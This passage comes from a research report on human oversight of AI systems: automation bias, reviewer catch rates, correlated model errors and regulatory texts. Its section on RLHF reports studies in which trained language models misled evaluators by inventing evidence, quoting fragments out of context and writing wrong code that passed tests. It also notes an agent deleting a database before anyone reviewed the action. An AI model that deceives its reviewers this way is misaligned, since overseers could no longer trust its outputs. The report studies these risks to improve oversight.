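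*Keeping an Eye on AI* accepts much of this criticism. It warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. But it describes oversight as more than checking individual outputs. Other staff can look for patterns across many decisions and have the system retrained or redesigned, and compliance officers can enforce legal duties. Someone comparing thousands of decisions could easily find that a system treats one group unfairly, which a caseworker may have no way to see.

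One reply to Green is that oversight serves purposes besides catching errors. Someone who is refused a benefit can bring a payslip that the system never had, and an official with authority can then change the decision. The official doesn't need to be unusually vigilant, because the applicant has pointed out the mistake. Jovchevski and colleagues add that people making high-stakes decisions have a duty to exercise their own judgment, and that deferring to a machine when the evidence contradicts it interferes with that duty.

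European privacy law already takes some account of this concern. It restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's top court ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender's decision depends decisively on it, even if a person at the lender could decide otherwise. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* concludes that a company could satisfy Article 14 and still have made an automated decision under privacy law.

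This reply works only where people know about a decision and have time to challenge it. Many of the people flagged in Michigan never saw the agency's questions. Someone wrongly put on a target list can't appeal. The reviewer then has to find the error without help from the person it would harm.

The other reply is that the law can require evidence that review works. This accepts part of Green's argument more than it rebuts Green, who also proposes requiring agencies to justify an algorithm and show that the planned oversight is effective before a democratic body decides whether to approve the algorithm.

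Gathering such evidence can be feasible. Suppose a regulator wanted 95 percent confidence that a group of reviewers catches at least 90 percent of a certain kind of error. The reviewers would have to catch 29 out of 29 planted errors. With one planted error in every 20 cases, the test would take 580 cases. Showing a catch rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence would take 299 planted errors without a miss, or nearly 6,000 cases. The planted errors would also have to resemble real ones, and the regulator would have to repeat the test when the system changed.

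### Awareness, training and measured performance

Bengio and colleagues conclude that automation bias persists with new AI tools, and that evidence of it in work with generative AI has grown since January 2025. They say its size and persistence seem to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. It may help to give people accurate expectations of a system and to make them think slowly before they accept an answer. They also mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff rely too heavily on AI, much as employers test staff with planted errors.

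The assessment by Bengio and colleagues gives little support to any universal remedy for automation bias. How useful a remedy is depends heavily on the setting. People often delegate work to AI for convenience, so making them do more of it themselves gives up some of the benefit. Researchers have few long-term studies and little access to records of how people use AI at work. Bengio and colleagues call it highly speculative that a widespread loss of decision-making skill would weaken society's ability to oversee AI.

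The main official texts differ in how much they ask for:

| Text | Awareness of automation bias | Training | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Required | Required for overseers | Oversight must be effective, but no minimum catch rate |
| Draft EU standard | Has its own clause | Has a clause on training material | Has a clause on testing for automation bias |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Understanding of the system's limitations | Required | Realistic weapon tests, but no minimum catch rate for operators |
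| Political Declaration, provision G | Part of training | Recommended | None |
| UN provisional text (May 2025) | Implied | One possible measure | Detection is one option |

The two binding texts in the table, the AI Act and the US directive, therefore do not specify how many errors a reviewer may miss. Anthropic measured how many errors reviewers missed on permission prompts, though no law required it to. A company that only had to show that its reviewers had been warned and trained would not have to measure this.

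## What the cases share, where they differ, and whether better systems leave more errors uncaught

Anthropic's test of permission prompts gives a catch rate for one kind of error. To learn whether review gets worse as systems improve, researchers would have to measure catch rates at several error rates, and they have rarely done so:

| Case | Reliability varied? | Catch rate measured? | Could the reviewer have found the error? | Direction of the result |
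|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence crews | No | No | Hardly, over Kuwait; yes, on the Vincennes | Unknown |
| Flight-simulator monitors | Yes | Yes: 33% with constant reliability, 82% with changing | Yes, from accurate gauges | Lower when automation is steadily good |
| Cadets identifying aircraft | No | In part | Usually, in the easier rounds | Misled less often than the public |
| Analysts with summaries and target lists | No | No | Only with time to read the sources | Unknown |
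| Paid reviewers | In theory only | No, derived from a model | Yes, with effort | Uncaught errors rise, then fall |
| Searchers for rare targets | Yes, by making targets rarer | Yes: 93%, falling to 70% | Yes | Catch rate falls |
| Teachers correcting grades | No | In part: nearly half the error remained | Yes, easily | Deferred more to harsh AI grades |
| Recruiters with AI advice | Yes | No | Probably, with more effort | Better AI, worse decisions |
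| Fact-checkers | Projected | No | Often, by searching the web | Better AI, fewer final errors |
| Recruited raters | No | Yes: about 20–37% unassisted | Often not | AI suggestions lowered it in one study |
| Developers approving commands | No | Yes: 14% | Mostly | Lower late in a session |
| Developers checking finished code | No | Yes: 39% | Yes, with the right test | Higher after feedback |

In most of these cases, people let through errors they could have found, but for different reasons. The crew that shot down the Tornado lacked information, the officers checking Lavender's lists reportedly lacked time, and the recruited raters often lacked knowledge. Telling any of them to be more sceptical would have helped little.

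The two experiments that come closest to testing a system upgrade had opposite results. Recruiters did worse with better advice, while the fact-checkers' projected results improved with a better model. Neither experiment followed the same reviewers from one version of a system to the next.

Other experiments vary how much of a job the machine does, rather than how often it is right. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) combined the results of many such experiments. More automation improved performance and reduced workload when it worked, but left people worse off when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

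Jamieson and Skraaning questioned in 2019 whether the lumberjack effect holds in complex workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that Jamieson and Skraaning had not properly tested it. The dispute matters for AI agents because they tend to take over more of the work as they become more accurate. A reviewer may then have to deal with rarer failures while knowing less about the task.

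### When more errors get through

The miss rate, 1 − q, is the share of errors that the reviewer fails to catch. An upgrade leaves more errors uncaught only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks:

new miss rate ÷ old miss rate > old error rate ÷ new error rate

These made-up figures show how it can go either way:

| System | Error rate (p) | Catch rate (q) | Uncaught error rate |
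|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Better | 5% | 33% | 3.35% |
| Better still | 2% | 33% | 1.34% |

The better system halves the error rate, but the share of errors that reviewers miss rises from 20 to 67 percent, a factor of 3.35, so more errors get through. If reviewers keep missing 67 percent, the new system's error rate has to fall to just below 3 percent before it lets fewer errors through than the old one. Below 2 percent, the new system with no reviewer lets fewer errors through than the old system with a good reviewer.

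The catch rates in the table resemble those from the 1993 simulator experiment, but that experiment compared changing reliability with constant reliability. Nobody has shown that halving a system's errors makes reviewers this much worse at catching the rest.

A reviewer can't miss more than 100 percent of errors, which limits how much damage a decline in their performance can do. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors, an upgrade that removes more than 80 percent of them must reduce the number that get through, even if the reviewer then stops looking. For a reviewer who catches 99 percent, the upgrade would have to remove more than 99 percent to guarantee a reduction. For the testers who refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, cutting the number of such commands by 14 percent would be enough.

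Upgrades are therefore most likely to increase uncaught errors where review works well today. This is also true in the earlier example of a fixed reward for each correct output, which uses Yin and colleagues' formulas for effort. A small improvement in the AI in that example lets more errors through if reviewers are catching more than half of them, and fewer if they are catching less than half.

Visual search provides real figures for a large drop in how often errors occur, if each target stands for an AI error. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that when Wolfe and colleagues cut targets from 50 to 1 percent of images, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent. At those rates, the number missed per 1,000 images fell from 35 to 3. The number had to fall, because only 10 targets remained per 1,000 images, fewer than the 35 people had missed before.

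A drop from 50 to 25 percent would not have guaranteed that. These experiments also provide little evidence about extremely reliable systems. Caruso and colleagues found that most studies of rare targets included them in 2 to 5 percent of images, and few used rates below 1 percent. They also warn that laboratory studies may exaggerate the effect, because participants in many of them learn after every image whether they were right, and people in few real jobs do.

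### When harm rises although the error rate falls

The uncaught error rate counts every error equally. Imagine an office that uses AI to prepare 1,000 payments a day. With the old system, the reviewer misses 20 errors a day, which cost about $100 each to fix, or $2,000 in total. With the new system, the reviewer misses only 10, but on an average day one of them sends a large payment to the wrong account and costs $5,000. The other nine still cost about $100 each, which brings the total to $5,900. The uncaught error rate has halved, from 2 to 1 percent, while the expected harm has nearly tripled.

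Better systems could produce this result in at least two ways. Developers may find it easier to remove common, minor mistakes than rare, serious ones. An employer may also trust a better system with more important work, where the same kind of mistake does more damage.

Assistance can also change which errors reviewers miss. Shi and colleagues asked raters about detailed plans for a household robot. By majority vote, unassisted raters recognised 89.7 percent of the unsafe plans, compared with 81.2 percent for raters who saw Sonnet's suggested answers and 84.9 percent for those who worked through Gemini's subtasks. Both assisted groups did better on safe plans. The comparison wasn't clearly randomised, but a manager who saw only the average would miss the lower recognition rate for unsafe plans, where an error could cause harm.

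The number of decisions may grow as well. In the made-up figures, the best system's uncaught error rate is about a third lower than the old one's. If the employer uses it for 50% more decisions, the number of uncaught errors returns to about its original level. That may still be worthwhile if the extra decisions are useful, as extra medical screening might be, but it is less so if they are air strikes.

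### Errors that repeat

Copies of one model can also make the same mistake everywhere at once. If 1,000 clerks each have an independent 1 percent chance of misreading a certain form, about 10 will probably get it wrong. If 1,000 offices use copies of the same model, nearly all may get it right or nearly all may get it wrong. The average error rate over many forms could be the same, but shared errors can produce a disaster that independent errors almost never would. One advantage of using copies is that somebody who notices the mistake can have it corrected in every office.

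Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. For 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, the average was 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models on another set, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

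Some of this agreement is unsurprising, because one wrong answer is often easier to mistake for the right one than the others are, for people as well as models. A greater concern is that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. If this trend continues, a second AI will become a less independent check as the remaining errors become harder for people to see.

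Shared errors also distort measurements of the error rate. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, less accurate models scored too high because the mistakes they shared with the grading model counted as correct. More accurate models scored too low, since their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the grading model had erred. An employer who measures p this way may misjudge how much review a system needs.

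Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. Even with 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked people at random, the figure would have been 0.3 percent. Many of those rejected everywhere were presumably weak candidates, so the 20 percent isn't an error rate. But a good candidate whom one model underrates may be rejected by the other employers too.

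People share mistakes too, which limits how much extra reviewers can help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells among images of white blood cells. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, individual students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous cells. A majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because voting amplifies errors that most voters make.

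If one objection were enough to flag an image, two students whose mistakes were independent would both miss only about 26 percent of the cancerous cells. But students who all expect cancer to be rare won't make fully independent mistakes, and this rule would also produce more false alarms.

### When reviewers spoil good work

The basic formula leaves out errors that the reviewer adds. Let r be the share of correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly changes. The final error rate is then

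p × (1 − q) + (1 − p) × r

Review improves the result only if the errors it removes, p × q, outnumber the ones it adds, (1 − p) × r. In the made-up figures, a reviewer could wrongly change almost 9 percent of the old system's correct outputs before review stopped helping, but only 0.7 percent of the best system's. Wrongly changing 1 percent of the best system's correct outputs would raise its final error rate from 2 percent without review to 2.3 percent.

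The raters in Shi and colleagues' study were much less careful than that. The unassisted raters' majority vote was right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all the questions, and the reverse was true on 15.5 percent.

Always using the raters' answer would therefore have corrected 127 of Sonnet's answers per 1,000 and made 155 correct ones wrong. A reviewer who looks at the AI's answer first would overrule it less often, but might also correct fewer errors.

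Rarer errors may even make some reviewers too eager to find them. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted borderline items into categories without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began including in it items they had previously left out. A reviewer who rarely sees a serious error and gets no feedback might likewise start rejecting outputs over minor flaws. In visual search, though, withholding feedback has not reliably had this effect.

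### How language models differ from older automation

A language model's mistake can be much harder to recognise than an abnormal engine gauge. It may be written in fluent prose, concern a subject the reviewer doesn't know, or be an omission. Shin predicts that people who trust a high-scoring model won't look for what it leaves out, but Shin's experiments tested models, not the people relying on them.

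Training could make this worse. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, usually by using a second model trained to predict those ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that sound right, RLHF may teach the model to give convincing answers even when they are wrong.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave 35 experienced readers a long passage, a question with two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of the answers. The readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a model's program worked. They could run the program and write their own tests.

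The researchers compared each model before and after RLHF, on questions that both versions got wrong:

| Task | Source of the reward in training | Wrong outputs approved before | Wrong outputs approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | A model of ratings on this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | A model of general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

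The models became barely more accurate, while the miss rate grew by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6. More errors therefore got through, because p did not improve enough to make up for the lower q, as it usually does.

Complacency doesn't seem to explain the change. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it. The trained models had become better at inventing evidence and keeping their arguments consistent. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could pass every test an evaluator wrote.

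### What a re-examination found

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the training code. The code cut the passages so short that roughly 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the model that supplied the reward never saw the passage. The trained model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and in their rerun it learned to answer with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

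They then repeated the training for the version with general chatbot preferences, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas it had stayed near 50 percent in the original. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose above guessing, but it didn't fall as the reward increased. So the missing text doesn't fully explain the original result.

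They did not repeat the experiment with human evaluators or retrain the programming model, whose training had also cut off about a third of the problems. They conclude that the original study probably exaggerated the effect, but still think the underlying risk is plausible. They say Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as realistic because people often can't check a long document either.

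The human results still describe how those particular models affected those evaluators. They are poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has the same effect, because a competent developer would normally let the model read the question's source. The dispute also suggests that the risk should be greatest when whoever supplies the reward can't check the answer, because a persuasive wrong answer may then get as much reward as a correct one.

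Wen and colleagues' comparison supports this. When they rewarded models for being correct, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. Advanced AI may increasingly work on questions that its raters can't check, which would recreate the problem without any mistake in the code. This argument is based on how the training works, and no experiment has yet measured the effect with people and a leading model.

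Reviewers' mistakes can also enter a system without any persuasion. Epping and colleagues trained image classifiers on labels from people who tended to miss rare cancerous cells. The classifiers detected those cells better when the researchers first corrected the labels for that tendency. Without such a correction, a company may train the next version of its system to repeat its reviewers' mistakes and then rely on the same reviewers to catch them.

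### Why reviewing AI can also be easier

People who review AI often have more time than the crew in Kuwait, who had about a minute. A report or program can usually wait while someone reads the sources, asks a specialist or runs another test. Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes per question. Other people with no time limit had supplied the correct answers, so the questions were within human ability, and a longer deadline might have raised the catch rate considerably.

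More review time doesn't always help. In Shi and colleagues' study, some forms of assistance made raters much slower without consistently making them more accurate. An agent may also act before anyone has reviewed the action, and someone who discovers the next morning that it deleted a database is too late to stop it.

Employers can also correct people's judgments after they are recorded. On a platform where people label medical images in contests, Epping and colleagues asked some participants for the probability that a cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no. People tended to give probabilities that were too low. The researchers knew the correct answers for some images, so they could estimate how far off people were and adjust the answers for the rest. This reduced errors substantially without requiring anyone to be more attentive.

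They also changed the practice images on which people received feedback. Cancerous cells made up 20 percent of the images people had to label, but raising their share of the practice images from 20 to 50 percent led people to miss fewer of them. An employer can therefore raise the catch rate by adding more errors to the practice cases, even if the AI's own error rate stays the same, much as airports plant weapons for screeners to find.

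AI can help with checking by finding a relevant document, running a program on unusual inputs or splitting a long question into parts that a person can answer. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, splitting questions into subtasks raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on the long-story questions that the model was least sure of, although there were only a few dozen of them. Both forms of assistance that Shi and colleagues tested raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. But showing people suggested answers lowered accuracy by 26 points on a set of factual questions, where the assistant couldn't search the web.

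Shi and colleagues recommend trying assistance that gives people evidence instead of a verdict, or that asks for their own judgment before showing them the AI's. They want researchers to test both on cases where the AI is confident but wrong, since a system is least likely to send those to a person.

Evidence is safer than a verdict only if the reviewer can trust how the AI chose it. Some of Wen and colleagues' models supported wrong answers with real fragments of the passage, taken out of context. A reader who checked these fragments against the passage would have found them there, but would also have needed to find what the model left out to catch the error. The intelligence analyst has the same problem with a summary of 400 messages.
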